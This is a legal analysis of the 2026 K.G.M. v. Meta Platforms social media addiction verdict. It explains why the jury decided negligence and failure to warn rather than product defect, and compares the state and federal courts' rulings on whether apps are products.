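# Platform design as product defect or negligence in the Meta and YouTube addiction verdict

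## The lawsuit, the verdict and the law it turned on

*K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* is a California personal injury case about the design of social media. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube were negligent in designing or operating their platforms and failed to warn adequately of the danger to minors. The jury awarded $6 million in damages, half compensatory and half punitive.

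That is a small sum for either company. The case matters mainly because thousands of similar suits are pending and claims over social media harms had seldom reached trial. The Social Media Victims Law Center, the plaintiff's own law firm, describes it as the first social media addiction case in the United States to reach a jury (*Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict*, 2026).

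### The plaintiff and the companies she sued

Court papers identify the plaintiff only by her initials, but her lawyers called her Kaley at trial. She is from Chico, California, and was 20 at the time of the verdict. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that she told jurors she was on social media "all day long" as a child. *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (Michigan Public, 2026) instead puts her start on Instagram at 11, and her lawyers' first court filing stated that she began using social media at 10. All of these ages are below 13, Meta's minimum for an account.

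She was 17 when she, her mother and several other families sued in 2023. In the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Complaint*, her lawyers alleged that she had developed a dangerous dependency on the platforms, anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that others barely notice. They wrote that her mother had said no to social media and tried blocking software, but that the platforms' design let a child get round both, and notifications then drew her back at all hours. They also alleged that a user had bullied her on Instagram and tried to blackmail her with sexual images, and that Meta did nothing until friends and family had spent two weeks urging others to report the abuser. The complaint therefore combined grievances about how the platforms worked with grievances about what people did and posted there. Federal law treats the two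 very differently, and much of the litigation consisted of separating them.

Meta's lawyers pointed to the plaintiff's turbulent home life and noted that no therapist had named social media as the cause of her troubles. YouTube's lawyers argued that YouTube is a video service closer to television than to social media.

K.G.M.'s claims in the 2023 complaint named Meta, Snap and TikTok, but not YouTube. By late 2025, Google was also a defendant in her case. In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied all four companies' requests to end the case without a trial. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), TikTok and Snap settled for undisclosed sums before the trial began. That left only Meta and YouTube as defendants at trial.

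### One case out of thousands

K.G.M.'s suit belongs to a group of state cases called JCCP 5255, referred to here as the California coordinated proceeding. Coordination puts similar suits from different counties before one judge, in this case Judge Kuhl, so that she can settle common questions of law once. In May 2023, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a 300-page Master Complaint with 13 legal claims. Each family then filed a short form adopting the parts that applied to it and adding its own facts. In her most important ruling, the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Kuhl tested the Master Complaint against the short forms of three other young people, and her decision also shaped K.G.M.'s case.

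Counts of the pending suits vary by date and by which suits are included. In March 2026, Michigan Public linked the trial to about 2,000 other suits. In June, *Meta and Google lose their bid for a new trial* (Drecksler, 2026) cited a Reuters figure of more than 3,300 in California's state courts alone.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees a parallel group of cases in federal court in Oakland. They are part of a multidistrict litigation, the federal version of coordination, in which one judge handles the pretrial work for suits from across the country. The plaintiffs include school districts, and the court refused to end the claims of one of them, Breathitt County's, in its *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). State attorneys general are also suing Meta in the same federal district, according to the California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta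 Secures Critical Win* (2026). Neither trial judge's rulings bind the other, but the two groups of cases share evidence, and the federal court supervised the plaintiffs' pretrial demands for information from Meta.

No court can try thousands of cases one after another, so judges usually try a few first, in what are called bellwether trials. Kuhl's first three plaintiffs were identified as K.G.M., R.K.C. and Moore. According to Courthouse News' *Social media companies face LA trial* (2025), the judgments in their cases should, at least in theory, form the basis of a settlement for everyone else. A bellwether verdict binds only the parties to it. The other plaintiffs and the companies can use it to gauge how a jury responds to the evidence, but they can learn only a little from one verdict about one young woman.

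### Two kinds of claim, and two ways to stop one early

Strict product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if it took every reasonable precaution. If a ladder snaps, the injured person has to prove that the ladder was defective and that the defect caused the fall. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, so the injured person would have to prove that the manufacturer designed, tested or sold the ladder with less care than a reasonable company would have used. A failure-to-warn claim can be based on either strict liability or negligence.

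A plaintiff who claims negligence must prove fault, which makes negligence harder to establish than a product defect in that respect. But she does not have to show that the thing that hurt her was a product, because people can also be negligent in running a service, a swimming pool or a radio contest.

Defendants in California have two main chances to defeat such claims before trial. The first is a demurrer, in which the defendant argues that a complaint states no valid claim even if every fact alleged in it is true. The judge must accept the allegations "no matter how unlikely or improbable", as Kuhl put it, quoting a practice guide, and decide only whether the law offers a remedy for them. When she refused to dismiss the negligence claim in 2023, she therefore did not find that Instagram or YouTube had hurt anyone. The second is summary judgment, a ruling made after both sides have gathered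 evidence that no disputed fact needs a jury. A defendant wins it by showing that the plaintiff's evidence, viewed as favorably as possible, could not support a verdict for the plaintiff.

Demurrers and summary judgment motions both apply to whole claims. A claim survives a demurrer if some of its allegations would support it, even if others would not, and a defendant that wants particular allegations removed has to file a separate motion to strike. At summary judgment, Meta asked Kuhl to rule on 20 individual injuries, features and warnings. She declined because California procedure does not let a judge divide a claim that way. The negligence claim therefore went to the jury as one claim, with no prior ruling on whether the evidence about each feature would have been enough by itself.

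### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Besides winning on California law, K.G.M. had to overcome the companies' defenses under a federal statute and the US Constitution, either of which overrides conflicting state law.

The statute is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Its key sentence, subsection (c)(1), says that no provider or user of an "interactive computer service" may be "treated as the publisher or speaker of any information" that comes from "another information content provider". So if a user posts something harmful, the law may not treat the website as though it had published the post itself. A later subsection forbids liability under state law that is inconsistent with this rule. Everyone in the litigation agreed that Instagram and YouTube are interactive computer services.

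Congress passed Section 230 partly in response to a New York ruling, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995). The court treated an online service as the publisher of its users' message board posts because it had deleted some offensive posts and left others up. Under that ruling, a service that removed nothing was legally safer than one that tried to remove offensive posts and missed some. Courts have since called this a "grim choice", and Congress meant Section 230 to spare companies from having to make it. Congress also stated other aims, including a free market in internet services and better tools for parents to restrict what their children see. Kuhl quoted earlier judges who had noticed some tension among those goals.

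The most important word for K.G.M.'s case is "treated". Instagram's engineers built infinite scroll, a feed that never ends, but the posts in it are mostly other people's. Meta argued that the feature had merely led her to watch that content, so blaming the feature meant treating Meta as the publisher. Her lawyers answered that she was suing over the feature itself.

The First Amendment restrains the government, but it can also limit a private suit for money like K.G.M.'s. A court that orders damages uses state power to enforce state law, and speakers who expect to pay for their audience's reactions will say less. California courts faced this problem before social media. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeals court threw out a wrongful death suit over song lyrics that had allegedly incited a suicide, because the plaintiff could not show that anyone had intended the music to cause one. In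 *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), however, the state's highest court upheld liability for a road death after a radio station sent listeners racing across the city for a cash prize. The station had also used only words, but it had used them to set up a dangerous contest.

Kuhl discussed both cases in 2023. Meta argued that the lawsuit attacks "its choices about how to organize and present third-party speech", which would make Instagram more like the record company. The plaintiffs' theory would make it more like the radio station.

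### From complaint to appeal

The rulings that follow are all Kuhl's.

- **October 13, 2023.** On the companies' demurrer, she dismissed the product liability claims, holding that the platforms are not "products" for that purpose. The negligence claim against all the companies survived, as did a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed risks.
- **July 19, 2024.** In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024), she granted part of a motion to strike. Section 230, she held, barred the plaintiffs from basing negligence on a failure to remove child sexual abuse material. Claims over viral "challenges" on TikTok fell as well.
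- **January 8, 2025.** In a further ruling on the complaints, she rejected a First Amendment argument that likened features such as endless scroll to a publisher's choices in compiling material.
- **September 22, 2025.** She allowed 10 of the plaintiffs' 11 experts on general causation to testify, as reported by Bronstad (2025), in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*. General causation means whether the platforms can cause such harms at all, as opposed to whether they harmed one particular person.
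- **November 5, 2025.** She denied summary judgment to Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in K.G.M.'s own case. Two claims remained, negligence and negligent failure to warn.
- **March 25, 2026.** The jury gave its verdict after a five-week trial, which Claims Journal (2025) had listed to begin on January 27. Deliberations took more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case*.
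- **June 9, 2026.** She denied the companies a new trial, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. She also denied them judgment notwithstanding the verdict, by which a judge sets a verdict aside because no substantial evidence supports it or the law forbids it.
- **July 2026.** Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7. YouTube followed on July 13, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

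### The question the jury answered

Supporters and critics have both called the outcome a product liability verdict. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that welcomed it, called the trial the "first product liability case" that any large technology company had faced. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, complained that the plaintiff's lawyers had won by treating the platforms as "defectively designed goods". News reports used similar language.

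The case is easy to mistake for one decided on product defect. The 2023 complaint calls Instagram a product throughout, and its first two counts were for strict product liability. The federal litigation also has "Products Liability" in its official title. Evidence about infinite scroll or autoplay could have supported a defect claim about as well as it supported a negligence claim.

The jury decided whether the companies had acted carelessly, not whether a product was defective. The first question in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) reads: "Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?" The second concerns causation, and the third whether Meta knew, or reasonably should have known, that the design or operation of Instagram was likely to be dangerous to a minor. In California, whether Instagram is a product is a question of law for the judge, and Kuhl had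 decided it in the companies' favor more than two years earlier. Meta and YouTube cannot overturn the verdict by persuading an appeals court that their platforms are not products, because they lost the trial even though they had already won that point.

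## Why the judge held that the platforms are not products

The plaintiffs had a reasonable argument that social media apps are products. The Los Angeles Superior Court's ruling of October 13, 2023 summarizes the Master Complaint as alleging that the companies mass-marketed their apps, distributed them through retail channels and advertised them for personal use. Everyone who signed up got the same software. The companies also called the apps "products" in their business dealings, but Kuhl gave that no weight because what a seller calls something does not determine whether it is legally a product.

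The complaint also listed 22 alternative designs that the plaintiffs considered feasible and cost-effective. These included verifying ages properly, giving parents effective controls, letting users limit their sessions, blocking use at certain hours, giving each feed a beginning and an end, and no longer clustering notifications to lure people back. The list matters because a plaintiff in a product case can often show that a design is defective by pointing to a safer one that serves the same purpose. Kuhl noticed that the plaintiffs had not said what that purpose was. One of their alternatives was an app without the defective features that still served its "social networking purposes", a phrase the complaint never defined.

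Four of the 13 claims depended on the apps being products. Two were for strict liability, one over design and one over failure to warn. The other two alleged the same faults but treated them as a manufacturer's negligence, which is also part of product liability law. Kuhl dismissed all four, which left the fifth claim, ordinary negligence.

### Neither tangible nor similar enough

Kuhl began with the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law that courts often follow but are not bound by. It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, qualify if people distribute and use them in a way sufficiently analogous to tangible property, but services do not.

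An app is not tangible because, as Kuhl put it, "one cannot reach out and touch" it. It is harder to say whether an app is sufficiently analogous to a tangible product. To decide, she looked at why courts had created product liability.

In the early twentieth century, someone injured by a factory-made good faced two obstacles to suing its manufacturer. She had usually bought it from a shop, so she had no contract with the manufacturer, and courts often rejected her claim because she lacked this direct link, called privity. She also had to prove that someone had been careless in a production process she had never seen. California's Supreme Court removed both obstacles in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), reasoning that manufacturers could prevent and insure against such injuries better than the people who suffered them.

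Kuhl saw neither obstacle in the social media cases. Users deal directly with the companies, and the plaintiffs alleged deliberate design rather than a hidden flaw that the companies had overlooked. They alleged that the companies had built features to maximize the time minors spent on the platforms, and knew or should have known that this would harm them. Kuhl called these "features" rather than "bugs". She saw "no moral ambiguity" in the allegations, and so no need to ask who could better bear the cost of an accident that nobody had anticipated.

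Her point about privity is stronger than her point about proof. A plaintiff who alleges that a company acted knowingly still has to prove it, and most of the evidence is in the company's files. Sanchez (2025), in *Are Apps Products?*, a student article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, notes that software companies routinely document and test their design choices but keep the records confidential, so an injured user may not know which safer designs a company considered and rejected. K.G.M. proved negligence, but she had evidence gathered for thousands of coordinated cases. A person suing alone over a less prominent app would find it much harder.

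Kuhl also doubted that the apps were uniform in the way mass-produced goods are. She accepted the allegation that each company applied a common algorithm to everyone. But the plaintiffs also alleged that the algorithm analyzed each user's behavior and tailored the experience to it. This made the platforms somewhat like services, which providers typically adapt to their customers and which courts leave to negligence law. She did not hold that they are services.

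### Software, flight charts, electricity and mushrooms

No American appeals court has directly decided whether consumer software is a product, according to Sanchez. The plaintiffs therefore had to argue from cases that came close to deciding the question.

*Hardin v. PDX* (2014) was the closest California case on software. A patient went blind after taking a drug, and the pharmacy's leaflet had omitted the manufacturer's most serious warning. PDX had modified its software to let the pharmacy print a shortened leaflet. PDX argued that information is not a product. The appeals court replied that the patient was blaming the program, not the information it produced, and that PDX had not shown her theory must fail. "Maybe so, but at this early juncture we cannot so conclude," the court wrote. Kuhl reasonably treated this as leaving the question open. She added that shortening a leaflet is a simple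 function that works the same way for everyone, unlike a feed that responds to each user.

The plaintiffs also relied on *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen* (1985), in which a plane crashed near an airport whose printed approach chart omitted the highest land nearby. The trial judge had not let the jury consider the product claim, reasoning that paper is not inherently dangerous. The appeals court reversed, holding that strict liability could apply to the chart's contents. If the information on paper can make it a defective product, the fact that software is intangible seems a weak reason to reject product claims over it.

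Kuhl distinguished the chart because every pilot who bought it got the same defect and because that defect was false information. The social media plaintiffs could not blame the companies for false or harmful posts without inviting a Section 230 defense. They had to say that the information in their feeds was irrelevant to their claims, which made the chart a poor comparison. The Restatement also criticizes the chart cases and suggests treating a false chart as a misrepresentation instead.

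In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after relying on a published guide. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a physical book may be a product but the ideas in it are not. The plaintiffs in the social media cases quoted a remark from the opinion that software might be a product if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". Kuhl gave the remark no weight as precedent because *Winter* did not involve software.

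Electricity was a harder case for the judge. In *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1985), a 7,000-volt surge entered a woman's home and shocked her as she tried to close a propane valve. The jury found for the utility on negligence, but the appeals court held that the woman could still pursue a claim that the electricity itself was a defective product. The court reasoned that strict liability would spare victims from proving carelessness, encourage safety and let the utility spread the cost among its customers.

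Kuhl conceded that some of this arguably helped the plaintiffs. She answered that if those policies were sufficient, virtually every personal injury claim would become a product claim, even if nothing involved could be called a product. That is a fair objection to relying on policy alone, but it does not explain why electricity counts as a product and an app does not. To explain that, she needed her argument that an app is not a fixed thing.

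### Testing a lawn mower and a feed

California has two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff may use either or both. Under the consumer-expectations test, jurors decide whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used or misused in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, they decide whether the design's benefits outweigh its risks, considering the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer alternative. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that, under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused her injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

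Both tests are easy to apply to one of Kuhl's examples, a gas-powered lawn mower. Consumers expect it to cut grass without cutting their feet. If it injures someone's foot, jurors can judge from ordinary experience whether it was as safe as people expect. They can also compare it with the same mower fitted with a guard, asking how many injuries the guard would prevent, how much it would add to the price and whether the mower would still cut well. These questions have reasonably clear answers because people agree on what a lawn mower is for.

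Kuhl thought that no such agreement exists about a social media platform. A grandmother may want only to see the latest pictures of her grandchildren, a business may want to find customers, and a teenager may want comments on her photographs. If Instagram's feed stopped after 50 posts, the teenager might sleep better, the grandmother might never notice, and the business might lose sales. It is unclear whose expectations should count as ordinary, or how a jury should add up the benefits. The algorithm also changes the feed in response to each person, so after a year the three would be using quite different feeds. Kuhl concluded that the tests assume a static product and that a platform is not one.

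Morgan Mitruka, a research fellow at the California Constitution Center, disputes this in *The platform is the product*, a SCOCAblog essay published after the verdict. She argues that Kuhl confused the platform with its output. A hammer is a product whether its owner uses it to build a house or hang a picture. Similarly, users see different posts, but the software that delivers them and keeps people scrolling is the same for everyone, so jurors would have a single design to evaluate. Mitruka compares a teenager using an app as intended to a patient taking a prescribed drug as directed, and says neither expects to become addicted.

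She is right that a variety of uses does not by itself defeat a product liability claim. People buy cars to commute, make deliveries or show off, and jurors can still decide whether the brakes were safe enough. The consumer-expectations test concerns safety, and the grandmother and the teenager may agree about that even if they want different things from Instagram. The hammer is a weaker comparison because it does not change in response to the person holding it. Her argument is strongest for features that work the same way for everyone, such as infinite scroll, and weaker for a recommendation algorithm or notifications timed to one person's habits.

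Her claim about what users expect is also weaker than it looks. The same SCOCAblog essay reports that about half of teenagers say social media has a mostly negative effect on people their age. A company could argue from this that the ordinary consumer does expect some harm. A plaintiff would probably be safer with the risk-benefit test, under which the 22 alternative designs would also count for more.

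### A course of conduct

Jurors applying either test look at the product and set aside what its manufacturer knew or intended. Kuhl thought this would leave out the central accusation, that the companies had manipulated features people wanted so that minors would stay on the platforms and the companies could sell more advertising. She wrote that treating the case as one of product liability would mean forcing a "four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole." She instead described it as being about a "course of conduct" that the companies carried out through their algorithms.

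This is a good reason to allow a negligence claim, but a weaker reason to forbid a product claim alongside it. Plaintiffs often bring both, as the woman in the electricity case did. Deliberate choices also don't usually take a case outside product law. Some defects are accidents, such as a bolt that leaves the factory cracked, but a manufacturer that sells a mower without a guard chose that design. Most design defects are "features" in Kuhl's sense. Her reasoning therefore depends heavily on the other two grounds, that a platform is not like a tangible good and that it is not a fixed thing.

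### The federal court's answer, one function at a time

A month later, Judge Gonzalez Rogers reached a different result in the federal cases. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023), issued on November 14, allowed product claims over several platform functions to proceed.

She applied the laws the plaintiffs had chosen, New York's for the strict liability claims and Georgia's for the negligence claims, rather than California's. Neither state had a settled definition of a product. She used the Restatement's definition, as Kuhl had, because she expected those states' highest courts to do the same. She dismissed the product claims brought under Ohio law because Ohio limits products to tangible things.

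The two judges reached different results, but Gonzalez Rogers also held that the platforms are not tangible. The plaintiffs argued that apps buzz and make noises, but she answered that the phone does that. She also said that employing "product managers" did not make a platform a product. She rejected the plaintiffs' comparison between downloading an app and buying a storage container, replying that "A social media platform is not like a container."

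But she also rejected the companies' argument that the platforms are simply services, and she criticized both sides for taking an "all or nothing" approach. For each function that the plaintiffs said was defective, she considered whether it resembled something tangible, whether it was closer to a service, or whether the complaint was really about ideas and expression, which product liability does not cover. For some functions, she needed only one of these comparisons.

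| Function the plaintiffs criticized | Why Gonzalez Rogers let the product claim proceed |
|---|---|
| Age verification and parental controls | They resemble locks on medicine bottles and televisions |
| Missing limits on the length and frequency of sessions | Timers, alarms and phones with screen-time limits do the same job |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | Users delete accounts themselves, whereas closing a bank account involves staff |
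| Missing labels on edited images | A label guides the viewer without changing the picture |
| Filters that alter a user's appearance or display a user's speed | A tool for changing content is distinct from the content |
| Requiring people to log in before reporting child sexual abuse material | This is a matter of interface and system design |

The list omits the features that attracted the most attention in K.G.M.'s case. Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds and recommendation algorithms, so she never decided whether those were products. Her order therefore gives less support than people sometimes assume for calling infinite scroll a defective product. She was also only ruling on a motion to dismiss, the federal counterpart of a demurrer. She called the labeling claim "a closer question".

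The judges also read the same precedent differently. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), two sets of parents blamed their sons' deaths in a speeding car on a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar their negligent design claim. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the appeals judges had assumed Snapchat was a product, "perhaps because they found it obvious". Kuhl said that nobody had asked them to decide whether it was one. Kuhl's reading is safer, because a court does not normally settle a legal point by assuming it.

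Gonzalez Rogers found *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022) the most similar case. A person hit by a Lyft driver argued that the company's app was defective because it trained drivers to keep looking at it. The Florida judge agreed that the app was a product. He reasoned that if Lyft had made washing machines for laundromats, it could not call the machines a service just because the laundromats provided one. The analogy helps answer the argument that anything used to provide a service must itself be a service. But the decision carries less weight as precedent than Gonzalez Rogers gave it, because she described it as an appellate decision when it came from a trial court.

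### The case for each approach

Sanchez supports examining functions separately because a ruling about a whole app tends to cover too much or too little. If Uber's app is not a product, the company avoids strict liability even for faulty software, but if it is a product in every respect, the company might be liable for a driver's crimes. In 2020 a California court decided that the app was not a product, and in 2024 a federal court decided that it was. The federal judge then considered the app's functions separately, treating missing safety alerts based on a rider's location as a possible product defect and missing background checks on drivers as a problem with Uber's service.

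Sanchez thinks Gonzalez Rogers was wrong to look for a physical counterpart to each function. The Restatement counts electricity as a product, though it has no physical counterpart. Such comparisons also depend on the judge's imagination. The judge in the Uber case likened the whole app to a phone accessory that could summon a car, which is not obviously a better comparison than the container that Gonzalez Rogers rejected.

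Sanchez proposes a replacement test based on what the user sees. A feature would be a product if the plaintiff could point to a visibly defective element of the interface. An entire app would be a product if people used it only for the company's own technology, without encountering human services or content made by other people. Infinite scroll would qualify as a product, since a designer can instead divide a feed into pages and have the user request each one. This test would be more predictable than searching for physical counterparts. But the plaintiffs also complained about how algorithms select posts and time rewards, which users cannot see. The test could therefore miss the parts of a platform that users are least able to notice and guard against.

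Mitruka would go further and treat the platform's whole architecture as a product. She relies on the California Supreme Court's statement in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) that the policies behind strict liability largely determine whether to extend it. That statement is a serious problem for Kuhl's warning that policy alone would turn every injury into a product case, but it doesn't fully answer the warning, because the court in *O'Neil* considered those policies and refused to extend strict liability.

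The SCOCAblog essay also contends that without strict liability the companies would have "no incentive" to make their platforms less addictive. This exaggerates, because negligence damages are an incentive too, as the verdict in K.G.M.'s case shows. A better argument is that strict liability would shift the loss when a company has taken reasonable care and its platform still hurts someone. Negligence law leaves that loss with the injured person, whereas a company with billions of users could spread it among them or its advertisers.

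Whether that is desirable depends partly on how confidently a court can identify the defect, which is relatively easy when a bottle explodes. When the alleged defect is that people enjoy an app too much, whether the company behaved reasonably is a more familiar question for jurors. This is the best argument for Kuhl's approach, and it does not require her doubtful distinction between bugs and features.

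Not all California judges have followed her. In *Neville v. Snap* (2024), families blamed Snapchat's design for the deaths of minors who had bought fentanyl from other users. Another judge of the Los Angeles court let the product claims past a demurrer, calling the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". He thought the question too unsettled to resolve on the complaint alone. Judges elsewhere have taken a similar approach to the dating app Grindr and, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes, to an AI chatbot.

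### What a plaintiff gains and loses

The electricity case shows how much strict liability can help a plaintiff, because the jury there had already cleared the utility of negligence. Product status also helps a plaintiff who alleges negligence, because a manufacturer owes its users a duty to design reasonably safe products and to warn of their risks. Once Gonzalez Rogers had found that the plaintiffs adequately alleged products, she needed little further argument to find that duty, and the companies agreed that manufacturers owe it.

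In return, the plaintiff has to identify a defective thing and connect her injury to it. Under the federal approach, she must show harm from a particular function, such as an ineffective age check, and her claim must not target decisions about content. *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), a suit over the tools for reporting harmful videos, failed on the second requirement. According to the law firm Dechert, the federal judge did not accept the companies' argument that such features fall outside the traditional definition of a product, but still dismissed the case. In a passage quoted by another firm, Benesch, the judge explained that the claim was an objection to the companies' decisions to leave reported videos up, "not an objection to the functionality of the reporting tool itself".

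An ordinary negligence claim can cover more of what a company did. Jurors can consider how it designed a feature, what it learned afterward and whether it kept operating the feature anyway, without deciding where a product ends and a service begins. Evidence of what executives knew becomes central. For K.G.M., who accused the companies of knowingly exploiting children, this was a reasonable trade. Kuhl's ruling would do far more harm to a plaintiff with good evidence of injury but little evidence of carelessness.

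On March 30, 2026, five days after K.G.M.'s verdict, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked Kuhl to let R.K.C., a minor from Florida, pursue a strict liability claim of the kind she had rejected in 2023. According to the Daily Journal's *Social media plaintiff's counsel make 2nd try at strict liability claim* (2026), she heard the arguments and deferred her ruling.

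## How negligence and failure to warn took the place of product defect

R.K.C.'s lawyers went back to strict liability days after K.G.M. won without it. In 2023, Kuhl had dismissed five of the Master Complaint's six negligence claims, leaving only ordinary negligence. Two of the five depended on the apps being products, and the other three were negligent undertaking, negligent concealment and negligence per se.

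To win on ordinary negligence, K.G.M. had to prove that Meta and YouTube owed her a duty of reasonable care in how they built and ran their platforms, that they breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. A judge decides whether a duty exists, and the jury decides the rest. Kuhl explained why the companies owed a duty in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints* (2023), the October 13 ruling in which she also held that the platforms are not products.

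### A duty that exists by default

Under section 1714 of California's Civil Code, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. California courts treat this duty of reasonable care as the default and should make an exception only if a statute or clear public policy supports one.

Because of this default, the newness of social media mattered much less for negligence than for the product claims, which required the plaintiffs to fit an app into a category that courts had developed for power tools and bottles. The plaintiffs could claim negligence without an earlier case about social media, because the companies had to justify an exception to the default. In its commentary on the verdict, the law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) called the duty to act reasonably a "centuries-old, bedrock legal principle."

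An appeals court had applied that principle to another app-based business earlier in 2023. In *Hacala v. Bird Rides*, a woman walking just after twilight tripped over the back wheel of an electric scooter that a customer had left in a dangerous place. Bird rented out its scooters through an app that also let it locate them and check how customers had parked them. The woman alleged that Bird had not removed badly parked scooters, though its city permit required it to, and knew that pedestrians could not see the scooters at night because they lacked proper lights. The court held that these allegations were enough to establish a duty to people like her.

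Kuhl reasoned that the social media companies were also managing their property when they designed and operated their platforms. The comparison is strongest on control, since Meta can change how Instagram works for every user far more easily than Bird can move a scooter. *Hacala* also helped the plaintiffs because Bird owed a duty for its own part in the accident even though a customer had left the scooter there. The injuries are less alike, because people open Instagram by choice and many come to no harm, while nobody chooses to trip over a scooter.

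The companies argued that they had no "special relationship" with their users. People generally have no duty to protect a stranger from a danger they did not create, but a special relationship, such as a school's with its pupils, can impose one. The plaintiffs had alleged a heightened duty to young users, whose brains are still developing. Kuhl did not decide whether such a duty existed, because the plaintiffs had also alleged that the companies' own conduct created the danger, and the ordinary duty was enough for that claim. This made K.G.M.'s complaint about notifications stronger than her complaint that Meta was slow to act against a user who was blackmailing her.

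### How Kuhl weighed the Rowland factors

A California judge who is asked to make an exception to section 1714 considers seven factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968): the foreseeability of the harm, the certainty that the plaintiff suffered it, the closeness of its connection to the defendant's conduct, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden of a duty on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance. These factors can only narrow the duty under section 1714, so the duty would remain unchanged even if all seven favored the plaintiffs.

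A judge considers a category of conduct rather than one person's case, so Kuhl asked whether this kind of conduct was likely enough to cause this kind of harm that a company might fairly have to pay for it. She did not ask whether Meta could have predicted what would happen to K.G.M.

**Foreseeability** is the most important factor, and Kuhl thought it weighed heavily in favor of a duty. In earlier cases, the California Supreme Court had looked at what information the defendant had. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), workplace safety standards should have alerted an employer that workers could carry asbestos fibers home to their families. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), government health orders had alerted an employer that workers could do the same with COVID-19. The social media plaintiffs alleged that the companies' own research and independent medical studies had put the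 companies on notice, and that the companies intended young people to use the platforms as often and as intensely as they did. The allegations about research were essential because a company can intend a child to scroll for hours without intending her to become ill.

Courts mostly use the **certainty of injury** factor to limit claims for emotional distress, especially claims by people who saw or learned of harm to someone else. The plaintiffs here were the users themselves, and they alleged harms beyond distress, including anorexia, sleeplessness and attempted suicide.

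On closeness of connection, the companies said the injuries were "several steps removed" from the features the plaintiffs criticized. Kuhl answered that the complaint alleged a direct link through continuous scrolling, notifications at all hours, in-app rewards and obstacles to parental supervision. How much each of these contributed to a plaintiff's injuries was a question for the jury.

The companies offered no argument about moral blame or preventing future harm, and Kuhl found that both factors supported a duty. She contrasted unsophisticated minors with companies that had "total control over how their platforms functioned", and thought that liability in a mass litigation would probably change how the companies behaved. The companies also did not argue that insurance would be hard to get, so that factor did not help them. Because Kuhl heard from only one side on these three of the seven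 factors, her ruling on duty is a weaker test of them than it may appear.

### The objection that the duty has no limit

The companies did contest the remaining factor, the burden on them and the community. They argued that courts had refused to impose a duty to prevent addiction to online services because no principle would limit such a duty.

There is a serious objection to imposing a duty to everyone who might become hooked on a service. Most entertainment businesses try to hold people's attention. Television writers end episodes on cliffhangers, game designers give players rewards at intervals, and slot machines pay out unpredictably. Some customers of each will lose sleep or money because they cannot stop. A company with such a duty may have to make its service less enjoyable for the many people who can stop, and it may not know in advance how much less enjoyable is safe enough.

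The companies' precedents gave their argument weak support. Kuhl called their use of *Kesner* "very misleading" because the passage they quoted concerned the general role of duty in preventing "potentially infinite liability" and did not mention addiction. They also cited a federal decision that an Indiana casino had no duty to evict a gambler who had asked it to keep him out. Kuhl replied that the gambler was an adult and had not alleged that the casino manipulated him into staying. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a boy and his parents claimed that ten years of violent television had turned him into a sociopath, and the judge said that courts were not equipped to set a standard for violence in the media. In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), an appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of the game Dungeons & Dragons over a player's suicide.

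Kuhl distinguished the earlier media cases, in which the plaintiffs had complained about content and the defendants could not have foreseen the harm. The plaintiffs before her complained that the companies had manipulated how young people engaged with their platforms, and alleged that the companies knew the likely effect of what they were doing. She said that a duty of care toward minors in these circumstances would not affect publishers who did not intend to incite harmful behavior.

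That answers the old cases well but leaves newer ones open. A children's game that gives rewards on a carefully chosen schedule, or a streaming service that automatically plays the next cartoon, comes close to what she described if the company knows that children are being harmed. The Master Complaint compares using social media to pulling a lever for an unpredictable reward, which is how a slot machine works. Husch Blackwell, another law firm, wrote after the verdict that it "remain[s] to be seen" whether the theory could apply to other software or gaming platforms.

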